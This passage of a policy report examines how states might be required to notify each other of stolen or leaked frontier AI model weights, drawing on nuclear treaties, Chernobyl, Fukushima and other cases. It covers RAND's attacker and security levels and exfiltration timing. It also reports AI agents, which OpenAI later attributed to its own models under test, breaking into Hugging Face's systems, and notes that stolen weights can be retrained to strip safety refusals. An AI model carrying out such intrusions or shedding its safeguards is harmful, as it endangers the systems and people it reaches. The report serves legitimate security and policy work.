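# Telling other states when frontier AI model weights are stolen or leaked: lessons from nuclear, health and cyber notification rules

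## What a weight breach is and why other states might need to know

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and its weights are stored in computer files. A weight breach occurs when someone obtains a usable copy of those files without permission. Developers have a commercial interest in preventing breaches. Governments have an interest too, because a model that can help customers find flaws in software or work through a problem in biology can give the same help to whoever takes it.

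Suppose a thief steals the weights of a company's best model. The company's government, the notifying state, may learn of the theft within days. Other governments, the receiving states, may have to deal with the consequences without knowing of the theft. No known treaty requires the notifying state to warn them.

### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American research organisation, says thieves would want the weights because they condense the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights does not have to repeat that work. They need only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or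 a piece of one), and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

Anyone who obtains the weights still needs enough computing power to use them. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage and run on racks of specialised chips, so most people with a laptop could not run one, but a state, a large company or a criminal group that rents machines under a false name might be able to.

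The holder of a copy also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can block requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone else runs a copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the holder can remove them with further training.

Unlike most theft, copying leaves the owner with everything they had. A stock check will show that uranium is missing, but a copied model goes on working, and the only traces are in access logs and network traffic. In an invented example, a model has one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, for a total of two terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. Limiting the connection to ten megabits per second would extend that to more than 18 days, which gives a security team a fair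 chance of noticing. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether developers could tolerate them.

### Theft, leak and three things that are neither

In a covert theft, someone secretly takes model weights for their own use. The nearest recent public example, a modest one, involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. It discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026, and a second followed on 24 October through a cloud supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group seeking money. The case shows how much a victim's account can change in a month. Fireworks at first found no evidence that anyone had reached its customers' models. Its later update, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers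 steal license information on thousands of drivers*, listed "incomplete models" as also affected for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on the same update, describes these as unfinished model weights. It is unclear whether the files were usable, so this may fall short of a weight breach, and nothing suggests that they belonged to a frontier model.

A leak makes the weights available to the public or to an open-ended group. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. The cases are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu, from the French company Mistral, in 2024. A theft becomes a leak if the thief later publishes the file. Until then, the difference matters for notification because a government can read about a leak in the press but may learn of a theft only if someone tells it.

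Unauthorised use of a model differs from a weight breach as long as the weights stay where they are. In LLMjacking, for example, criminals steal the keys that businesses use to access commercial models, then resell the access. Greig reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The victim can stop this abuse by revoking the key, but has no comparable remedy once the weights have been stolen or leaked.

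Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, copies abilities without taking the weights. Much of it is ordinary practice. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, traces the technique to Google researchers in 2015 and says developers now commonly use it to produce synthetic training data. Political language blurs the distinction between distillation and theft. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a bill in Congress against the unauthorised acquisition of models, called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. RAND also lists distillation among the ways to attack a model. For a notification rule, however, distillation and weight theft have little in common. Distillation produces a new model that resembles the old one in some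 respects, so there is no stolen file for another state to look for, and often no single moment when the loss occurred.

In a deliberate open release, the developer itself publishes the weights. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did this with GLM 5.2, under a licence allowing unrestricted commercial use, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, used GLM 5.2 after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the company wanted a commercial model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the provider's safety guardrails blocked its queries. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could refuse the work or see the data. It was entitled to use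 the model and did so for defence, but a thief could run a stolen model with the same freedom.

### Who steals weights, and who would notice

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should be able to stop each category.

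| Attacker category | Who belongs to it | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
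| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest | SL5 |

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state.

Later work has mostly filled in the top of this scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into a standard for AI data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind the models, which is harder to contain because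 it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. All of this work concerns protection. The 2024 study describes planning for the harm after a breach as important but leaves it out of scope, and warning other states is part of that planning.

According to the RAND study, most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. Because a state can report only the breaches it has found, a duty to notify would reveal leaks and clumsy thefts far more reliably than the operations of a first-rate intelligence service.

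By December 2026 no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, describes several near misses. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, though OpenAI says the hacker reached only internal chat channels. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room; he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. The article describes none of these as a theft of weights. Given what RAND's experts said about secrecy, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that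 no theft has happened.

### What a warning is good for, and why it may not come

A receiving state could do at least three things with a notice. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the state could press hospitals, banks and power companies to patch their systems before the thief uses it. The state could also watch for misuse, knowing which model to look for. Hugging Face could not at first identify the model behind the July attack, and considered both a tampered commercial model and an open-weight one. Several days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models, under test, were responsible. Those models had not been stolen, but investigators of an attack using a stolen model would also start without knowing which model was responsible. Finally, the state could look for copies, for instance by asking cloud companies to check for files that match the stolen model. This would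 work better against a single thief who rents computing power than against a leak that thousands of people have downloaded.

Rivals might want such an exchange as much as allies do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that hostile states do cooperate on dangers that cross borders and that none of them can manage alone. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Their paper is about joint research, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests judging a breach notice by whether the sender can say enough to be useful without revealing anything sensitive.

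The notifying state still has reasons to keep quiet. The news is embarrassing, particularly for a government that has told others to trust its companies' security. It could hurt share prices or the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The government may know of the theft only because it has a source inside the thief's organisation, and a notice could expose that source. And if the thief does not know the theft has been detected, a warning that leaks back to them ends the chance to track where the copy goes.

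Some of these reasons are better than others. Protecting a source or a live investigation can justify a delay, or a notice with few details, but it seldom justifies permanent silence towards states in real danger. Embarrassment and market losses are probably strong motives for silence, but they are poor justifications for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo observes that AI companies experience only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their systems, and so invest too little in preventing it. Governments face a similar imbalance, because admitting a breach harms their own country while much of the benefit of a warning goes to people in other countries.

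### The general law on warning other states

States have obligations under general international law even where no treaty applies. The leading case on warnings is the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court found that the mines could not have been there without Albania's knowledge, although it did not find that Albania had laid them. Albania therefore had a duty to tell shipping about the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. The Court based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. It also held that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a state knows what happens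 there, but that the injured state could rely more freely on indirect evidence.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, came closer to a general notification rule in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under Article 17, a state must notify others likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means" available, and pass on all relevant information. The articles never became a treaty, although a state can argue that parts of them reflect customary international law. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, which would cover most of what a government knew about a stolen model.

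Neither text clearly covers stolen weights. The mines in the Corfu Channel lay at a known place in Albania's own waters, and the ships in danger were already on their way. Stolen weights have usually left the notifying state's territory, nobody can say whom they will harm or when, and the state may itself be a victim of the theft. A lawyer could still argue from the considerations of humanity, which are not limited to the sea, but no known judgment has extended them that far. The 2001 articles apply to activities that risk significant harm across borders "through their physical consequences". The drafters were thinking of sites such as chemical plants and dams, where an accident sends something harmful across a border. Training a model sends nothing across a border, and if a thief later uses the model to shut down a foreign power grid, the physical damage would result from the thief's own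 decision, perhaps years afterwards and in a third country. A government that kept quiet about stolen weights would therefore break no rule that another state could readily point to.

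## Stolen nuclear material: Article 5 of the amended CPPNM

States already have a notification rule for stolen nuclear material in Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), which opened for signature in 1980 and was amended in 2005. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) describes the amended treaty as the only one that legally obliges states to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. Article 5 covers what happens when that protection fails. Of the existing notification rules, it deals with the event most like a weight breach, because in both cases someone takes something dangerous from a guarded place and people in other countries may be harmed.

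### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 of the consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* begins by requiring each party to name a point of contact and make it known to the other parties. A state can do this before anything has gone wrong, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy.

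Article 5(2) covers "theft, robbery or any other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, "or credible threat thereof". A party must take "appropriate steps to inform as soon as possible" the other states "which appear to it to be concerned" and, "where appropriate", the IAEA and other relevant international organisations. The states concerned then exchange information, for instance to check that a shipping container is intact, and help to recover the material.

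This trigger is broad. A theft sets off the duty whether or not the notifying state expects anyone to be harmed. There is also no minimum quantity, because the treaty defines nuclear material by type (plutonium, enriched uranium, uranium-233 and natural uranium that is no longer ore). It grades material by category only to set how heavily states must guard it. The duty falls on "a State Party", which need not be the one that lost the material. On a literal reading, a government that learns of a theft in another country must also pass on the warning.

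The amendment added the third paragraph, which covers sabotage, defined as a deliberate act against nuclear material or a nuclear facility that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. A party that knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another state must decide on appropriate steps to inform that state as soon as possible. If the sabotage happens on its own territory, it must inform the states it thinks are likely to suffer radiological effects. A state may also ask others for help, and they must promptly say whether they can give it. The duty to report sabotage at home is narrower than the duty to report theft, because it applies only when the state thinks radiation is likely to affect other states.

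### How much the notifying state decides for itself

Suppose two kilograms of enriched uranium disappear from a warehouse near a border. The government telephones only its neighbour that evening, but the smugglers are heading for a port on another continent. The government still has a good argument that it complied, because Article 5 requires it to inform only the states that appeared to it to be concerned.

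The other terms are just as vague. "Appropriate steps" could mean a formal diplomatic note or a private conversation between two intelligence services. "As soon as possible" sets no deadline in hours and no starting point. The period could begin with the theft, when someone notices that material is missing from the inventory, or when investigators rule out a bookkeeping error. Article 5 also does not list what a notice must contain, and Article 6 lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would endanger its security.

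Other states have few means of checking compliance. The treaty provides for no inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nuclear security organisation. Disputes can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a party may opt out of both. NTI lists 17 that have done so, including China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

This discretion still has limits. The duty to inform is phrased as an obligation ("shall"), and states must carry out treaties in good faith. A government that knew of a large plutonium theft and told nobody could hardly claim that no other state appeared to be concerned. Article 5 is weakest in moderately serious cases, where a state can present a late or partial warning as reasonable.

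### What the amendment changed

The amended text differs in several places from the original, which is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

| Subject | 1980 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | A central authority and contact point responsible for physical protection and for coordinating recovery | A contact point for anything within the treaty's scope |
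| Organisations to inform of a theft | "International organizations", none of them named | The IAEA by name, and other relevant organisations |
| Sabotage | No duty to inform | A separate paragraph on threats and on actual sabotage |
| Protection standards | Material in international transport | Also domestic use, storage and transport, and nuclear facilities |
| Military material | Outside the treaty, which covers only peaceful uses | Expressly excluded, along with any facility that contains it |

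The 1980 text of the CPPNM set standards for guarding civilian nuclear material only during international transit, but under Article 2 its duty to report a theft also covered material in domestic use and storage. *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (Davenport, 2022) describes the original requirements as limited to international transit, which is true of the guarding standards but not of the reporting duty.

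The amendment hardly changed the core sentence on warning other states about a theft. Both versions contain the words "appropriate steps", "as soon as possible" and "appear to it to be concerned". The parties had twenty-five years to find fault with this wording, and NTI traces the amendment to fears of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which would have been a good moment to add a deadline. They widened much of the treaty but kept the discretion this sentence gives states. They may have been content with it, or nobody may have wanted to reopen it.

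### The military exclusion

The treaty does not apply to nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes", or to a facility containing such material. A theft from a weapons store, which could be the most dangerous kind, therefore creates no duty under Article 5. The preamble leaves the protection of military material to the state that possesses it.

The line between civilian and military use is workable for nuclear material because a given lump of plutonium is in one place and has one use at a time. Identical copies of an AI model can serve a bank and a defence ministry simultaneously. If the military exclusion applied to the model, a government could exempt it from notification by signing a single defence contract. If the exclusion applied to the facility, as it does in the nuclear treaty, one military customer in a data centre could exempt every model stored there. Neither version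 makes much sense for the state that would be notified, because a thief gets the same file from the civilian copy as from the military one.

Another provision, Article 2(4)(b), could cause trouble if drafters copied it uncritically. It excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which are left to the laws of war, and the activities of military forces in their official duties, to the extent that other international law governs them. Some of the most capable hacking groups belong to military services, so a government that wanted to keep quiet could argue that a theft by such a group was a military activity outside the rule. The better reading is that the provision covers the soldiers' conduct, not the victim's duty to warn others, but drafters of a rule for weights should make this explicit.

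States would probably reject a rule with no military exclusion. A narrower exclusion might apply only to models that a state built for military use and never made available to civilian customers. Some serious breaches would still go unreported, but the rule would cover commercial frontier models even when armed forces also use them.

### Practice under the treaty

By 2025 the CPPNM had 165 parties, of which 138 had also joined the amendment, according to an IAEA text republished by Energy Jobline (2025). The treaty requires the other 27 to warn of thefts but not of sabotage.

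The parties to the amendment held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, attended by 106 of the then 129 parties. The IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022) records that they found the amended treaty adequate as it stood. They reaffirmed the importance of contact points and of exchanging information under Article 5. They also urged the parties that had not yet reported their national laws under the treaty to do so without further delay.

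The document gives no figure for notices sent under Article 5 and does not assess whether parties warned each other in time. A second conference, planned for 5–9 April 2027, may not fill that gap. Neakrase argues that the review of implementation should be a discussion of progress and difficulties, not a formal reporting or assessment exercise. This may well keep the atmosphere friendly, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether Article 5 works. However, NTI lists a meeting of the contact points in each year from 2021 to 2024, with another scheduled for December 2025, so the officials who would have to send a warning have some chance of knowing each other.

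Better numbers come from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, a voluntary system outside the treaty. The IAEA set it up in 1995 so that states could share information about nuclear and other radioactive material that had escaped official control. It held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 730 of these, or about 16%, were thefts or attempted thefts. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359, or nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

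Most of the entries would not fall under Article 5 anyway. In IAEA figures from 2024, 14% of incidents involved nuclear material, while 59% involved other radioactive material, such as the sources used in medicine and industry. The most serious cases are rare. When the database held 3,686 incidents, the IAEA counted 290 as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Of those, 12 involved highly enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

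The database is also slow. NucNet, a nuclear news service, reports that 34 of the 145 participating states submitted 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, and that the IAEA attributed the rise to states reporting older incidents. The figures don't show whether the other 111 states had nothing to report or chose not to report it. The database is useful for finding patterns over decades, but a state that needed to close its border immediately could not rely on it.

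More than half of the recorded thefts took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was close to 70%. Developers also move model weights, both between their own data centres and to the cloud companies that run models for customers. A rule that covered only breaches at the developer's premises could miss many of the places where a thief might steal a copy.

### Rewriting the clause for model weights

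Drafters would first need to reconsider the word "taking". Many countries' criminal laws define theft as depriving the owner of something, and copying leaves the developer's own files in place. A government that wanted to avoid notifying other states could therefore say that nobody had taken anything. "Unlawful taking" also fits badly when a person receives the weights lawfully, for research or testing, and then posts them online. Drafters could avoid both problems by covering anyone who obtains, keeps or discloses a usable copy without permission.

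The phrase "credible threat" would be worth keeping because it would cover an intrusion in progress. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds an intruder using an administrator's password on the servers that hold its best model. The logs show no large transfer, but two weeks of logs are missing. Article 5's wording would require the government to warn other states now, whereas under a rule limited to completed thefts it could wait for proof of copying that might never arrive.

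A government may never learn whether such a threat was carried out, because no stock check can show whether someone copied the weights. Developers also face constant intrusion attempts, and if a government reported every one, other states would soon stop reading its warnings. A threat should therefore count as credible only if the intruder had enough access to copy the weights, which would exclude a phishing email that an employee deleted.

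The nuclear wording fails most badly on the choice of recipients. Stolen uranium has to be transported, so the states most obviously concerned are the neighbours, the countries along a likely smuggling route and perhaps the intended destination. Those states have some basis for complaining if they are not told. Stolen weights can reach any country within hours, and the thief can then use them against a target anywhere. Every state is therefore concerned to some degree, and none can show that it is more concerned than the rest. A state could tell two close allies, or nobody, and defend either choice. Because this discretion is nearly unlimited, a rule for weights would have to settle in advance who receives a notice by default.

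Only part of the sabotage paragraph would work for model weights. When sabotage happens on a state's own territory, its duty to inform other states depends on radiological effects, which specialists can estimate from the weather and the amount of material released. No comparable calculation would show which countries a stolen model will harm. The duty to warn another state of a threat on its territory is more useful. Intelligence services sometimes learn of a planned hack before the victim does, and a government that discovered a plot against a foreign developer's model could warn that developer's government in time to stop it.

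### Too soft to bind, or soft enough to accept?

Critics can argue that Article 5 barely imposes a duty, because the state that owes the warning decides whom to tell, how and when. Without inspections or published records, an injured state would rarely learn that it should have been warned. Even if it did, it might have no court to go to, because so many states have opted out of binding dispute settlement.

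The argument for the soft wording is that it led governments to accept the duty. NTI attributes the treaty's limited scope to states' position in the negotiations that physical protection was a domestic matter. That position has hardly changed. The amended text still makes each state entirely responsible for protection, and Nilsson, who directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, describes nuclear security as a solely national responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025). Governments that agree on little else have joined the amended treaty on these terms. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all sent representatives to the 2022 conference as parties to it. Even with its soft wording, the amendment took almost eleven years to get enough ratifications to enter into force.

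Broad wording has another advantage, which Neakrase notes about the treaty as a whole. Because the text sets objectives and does not list particular methods of attack, it can cover cyberattacks or the misuse of AI without another amendment. This matters given how long the last amendment took, and it would matter more for a rule about AI models, which would become outdated sooner than one about plutonium.

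The reply explains why states joined, but it does not show that they warn each other. It also rests on an inference, since NTI's account concerns the treaty's scope, not the wording of Article 5. Nobody has shown that a three-day deadline, for example, would have driven parties away. The bargain looks worse for weights than for uranium. With uranium, physical facts partly make up for what Article 5 leaves out, because a stock check can reveal a loss and its location suggests which states to tell. Neither helps much with weights, so the same loose wording would constrain a government less. Drafters could reasonably copy the contact points and the trigger that requires no proof of harm, and leave states some freedom over what a notice contains, but they should not let states choose whom to tell of a breach and when.

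## Nuclear accidents: the 1986 Early Notification Convention and its cross-border test

Article 5 of the CPPNM leaves a state to decide which other states a theft concerns. The Early Notification Convention, which covers accidents, requires a state to notify others if a release of radioactive material could reach another state and matter there. Drafters of a rule for weight breaches might well copy this cross-border test, since governments have little reason to warn each other about purely domestic events. The convention also has a better-documented record than Article 5, because other countries can detect a radioactive cloud even if nobody reports it.

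### From the explosion to the treaty

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing that weekend. Zerkalo's *The Two Realities of Chernobyl* (2026) recounts that officials kept preparing for the May holidays while the wind carried radiation hundreds of kilometres.

The cloud reached Sweden on Sunday. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that some of the country's permanent monitoring stations, set up in the era of nuclear weapons tests, registered rising radiation that day. The institute heard of a problem only on Monday. According to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, the first high readings came just before 7 a.m. that day from Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. Monitors at the gate sounded the alarm as employees left after walking across open ground. Managers suspected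 their own reactors and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

The institute got the news at about 10 a.m. At 12:15 p.m. the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran sensitive air samplers to check whether other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. Its scientists analysed a filter from Stockholm, and the mixture of radioactive substances on it showed that there had been a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

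Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement. It acknowledged an accident and a damaged reactor, and mentioned aid to those affected and a government commission, but gave no time, cause or estimate of the release. The White House said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported.

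The delay lasted nearly three days, and a warning on Saturday would have given Sweden roughly a day to prepare. With that warning, Forsmark would not have sent its staff away for an accident in another country. The authorities could also have kept cows indoors sooner, which was their most useful measure. Once they did, radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit, even where fallout was heavy.

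The IAEA's General Conference adopted the convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and three gave it that day, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty took effect on 27 October, far sooner after adoption than the CPPNM amendment did. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

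### When a state must notify

Article 1 of the treaty, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets four conditions, all of which an accident must meet:

1. It involves a listed facility or activity of a party, or of a person or company under that party's jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to.
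3. The release has crossed an international border, or may do so.
4. The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The words "likely", "may" and "could" mean that a government cannot wait to give warning until someone abroad has received a harmful dose. However, the treaty does not define "significance" or specify a dose or quantity, and the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement.

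The list of facilities is more precise. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioactive isotopes used in farming, industry, medicine and research, and isotopes that power spacecraft. The list omits nuclear weapons, but unlike the CPPNM, the convention has no general exclusion for military material, so on a literal reading it covers a submarine's reactor.

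Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily. It does not mention weapons, but it is the clause a state would most naturally use to report a weapons accident. In a declaration recorded in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022), Egypt refers to statements by China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that they were ready to report accidents outside Article 1 that might have radiological consequences across borders. These statements were political promises that the treaty did not make binding.

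When all four conditions hold, the notifying state must act in two steps. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected what has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" send whatever it knows that would help those states to limit the harm. Article 5 lists the contents, including:

- the facility, the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
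- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- the weather and the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures taken or planned.

The state has to provide only the information it has at the time, but must send updates as the emergency develops. This two-step approach is worth copying for weight breaches, because a government that knows only which model is affected could send a short first notice and investigate afterwards. The timing rule is less useful because, although "forthwith" is stricter than the CPPNM's "as soon as possible", neither convention sets a deadline in hours or says when the time starts running.

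### Fukushima, 2011

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011 and caused a tsunami. The IAEA learned of the danger to four nuclear plants from its own seismic safety centre and contacted the Japanese regulator at 07:21, before Japan had sent it any message (IAEA, 2011). The IAEA's log gives conflicting times for Japan's first message, 08:06 and 08:45. That message mentioned only the Onagawa plant. The second, at 09:45, also named Fukushima Daiichi, where the serious accident was unfolding. Six minutes earlier, the IAEA had asked weather centres to model a possible release from that plant.

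Japan sent a message naming the right plant four hours after the earthquake, which was fast, especially for a country dealing with a tsunami. It kept sending information, with more than 950 messages by early June. Yet according to a footnote in the IAEA's report, Japan provided its information under Article 3, the voluntary clause. The report gives no reason. Japan may have judged that the release would not be significant for another state, which it could do because the fourth condition was undefined.

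The choice of clause mattered more in April, when the plant's operator released over 10,000 tonnes of contaminated water into the Pacific to make room for more heavily contaminated water. *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated* (Maclean's) reports that South Korea and China criticised Japan for giving no advance warning. According to *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (Kyodo News, 2011), the foreign minister replied that Japan had briefed diplomats in the country hours beforehand and had informed the IAEA. The government's spokesman said Japan had not contacted individual neighbours because the discharge was on the Pacific side and would not immediately contaminate their countries. Japan had shared a good deal of information, but its neighbours disagreed with it about who needed to be told and when.

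### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in most of Europe found ruthenium-106 in the air, where it is not normally present, so someone must have released it. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, reports about 400 measurements collected by the IAEA. The highest was 0.15 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre of air, in Romania. The absence of other artificial radioactive substances ruled out a reactor accident and suggested that the ruthenium came from a plant that reprocessed spent fuel or made radioactive sources.

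Several laboratories used the measurements and weather data to estimate where the release came from, and ASN reported that their simulations pointed to the southern Urals. A statement from ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators (*2017*), puts the most plausible area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied being the source and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, announced on 24 November that it would set up a commission with Russian and European experts. The commission met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion, and the European regulators' request to take measurements on site received no positive answer. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, later found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian nuclear activities, which removed one possible excuse for not notifying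 other states.

ASN wrote that no country had told the IAEA it was the origin, "as required by the 1986 convention". But the convention may not have required notification, because the state of origin could argue that the accident was serious at home but of no significance abroad. IRSN (2018), the French radiation protection institute, concluded that the concentrations in Europe posed no health or environmental problem, although the original release must have been large. Within a few tens of kilometres of the source, contamination could have exceeded European food limits.

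This argument relies on hindsight. The convention's test is whether a release "could be" significant, and on the first day a government facing a large release would not yet have known how far the wind would dilute it. The better reading is that the government should have given notice. But Russia never had to defend the narrower reading, because it denied that there was anything to report.

A smaller episode in June 2020 shows what happens when no state admits to a release. The IAEA learned from a journalist's question that a station in Sweden had detected unusual radioactivity. It asked 44 states in the European region for their measurements and for any event that might explain them. According to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), every state that replied, including 37 of the 44, reported no such event on its territory. The IAEA judged that the source was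 likely a reactor in operation or under maintenance, but that it could not locate the release without a report from the state of origin. The levels were harmless, so there may have been no duty to notify.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion occurred near the Nyonoksa missile test site on Russia's White Sea coast. Krzyzaniak (2019) gives a day-by-day account. The defence ministry described a fire during a test of a liquid-fuelled engine and said radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported on its website that radiation had risen briefly, then took the report down that evening. Two days later Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said five of its employees had died in a test involving isotopes. In October a US official said the explosion resulted from a nuclear reaction that occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed.

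Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that the IAEA contacted Russia. Russia replied that the convention did not apply, because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

The first part of this answer is doubtful if the missile contained a reactor, since the convention covers reactors anywhere and does not require them to have a peaceful purpose. If the missile contained only isotopes, Russia had a better case, because the convention covers isotopes only in civilian uses and in spacecraft. The second part is stronger in either case. A Norwegian station near the border detected radioactive iodine a week later, but it detects iodine six to eight times a year, and this reading could not be linked to the accident. Russia could have argued, without mentioning the military, that nothing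 significant had crossed a border.

Russia did not warn Norway through other channels either. The two countries have had a bilateral notification agreement since 1993, and the Norwegian government's *Agreement on notification of nuclear incidents between Norway and Russia* describes later work to add concrete procedures. Nilsen (2022) reports in *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North* that Russia gave Norway no information about the White Sea explosion and has never informed it of an accident involving a military reactor. A government developing a model for its armed forces might also fail to tell other states about a breach, even if a rule for weights required it to.

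### What would "transboundary" mean for stolen weights?

Several parts of the 1986 trigger would suit breaches of model weights. The list of facilities could become a list of models, and "likely to occur" could cover an intrusion in progress, as "credible threat" does in Article 5 of the CPPNM. The phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" covers private companies, but it could also require two states to notify, for instance if an American developer's model were stolen from a data centre in Norway. The word "accident" would have to be dropped, because theft is deliberate.

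The cross-border condition is harder to adapt. It could mean that the weights cross a border, that whoever took them is abroad, or that someone could use the model to cause harm abroad. The table shows how each reading would apply to five hypothetical breaches.

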